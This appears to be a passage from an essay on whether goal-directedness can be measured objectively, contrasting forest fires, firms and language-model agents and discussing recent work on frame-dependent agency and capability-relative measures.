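A forest fire is not an agent with the goal of burning as much as possible, because it responds to the fuel in front of it but not to what will follow from burning that fuel. If a fire reaches a dry patch that is a dead end and a damp patch that leads to a thousand hectares of forest, it will still spread into the dry patch. A crew carrying out a planned burn does take these consequences into account, so the crew and its fire together are an agent.

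But a modeller could instead treat the route by which flames first reach a cabin as the decision and the travel time as the objective. When a crew clears the grass, fire no longer spreads quickly along that route, and the first flames to reach the cabin come through the timber instead. This description misleadingly makes the fire seem to adapt, when the fire was already spreading along both routes and the "decision" is only a name for whichever flames arrive first. The informal definition still allows this description.

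*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that this problem is general. Whether a system is an agent depends on several prior choices, including where to draw its boundary and what to treat as the source of its actions. In some cases, one plausible choice of variables reveals an agent and another doesn't. Rajcic and Søgaard go further, concluding that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively and that a score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. They also ask how finely we should specify a goal. The same match may be evidence both that a tennis player wants to win and that she wants to win within an hour.

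Some newer measures are designed to reduce the modeller's freedom. Tom Everitt and co-authors proposed in 2025 to estimate first what a system is capable of, and then how fully it uses those capabilities for a task. This would be useful for the small Texas electricity companies, whose bids were poor partly because good bidding takes skilled staff. A company that does its best with two clerks may be pursuing profit as hard as one with a trading floor. For a fire, the result is meaningless, because we can learn what a fire is capable of burning only by seeing what burns, so it will always appear to use its capabilities fully.

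*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies behaviour and also searches AI models for internal representations related to their goals. It notes that behavioural experiments can identify a goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the system behaves optimally and that the observer sees everything relevant. An investigator could similarly look for a firm's goals in its budgets and meeting minutes. There is nothing comparable to read in a forest fire, or in the births and deaths that make up natural selection.

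Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score is relative to a model, but it doesn't follow that any model is as good as any other. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, and people can still be wrong about how fast a car is going relative to the road. An economist can choose to treat a supermarket's price endings as its decisions and profit as its objective, but she then needs the sales data to find out whether the endings changed as a profit maximizer's would have.
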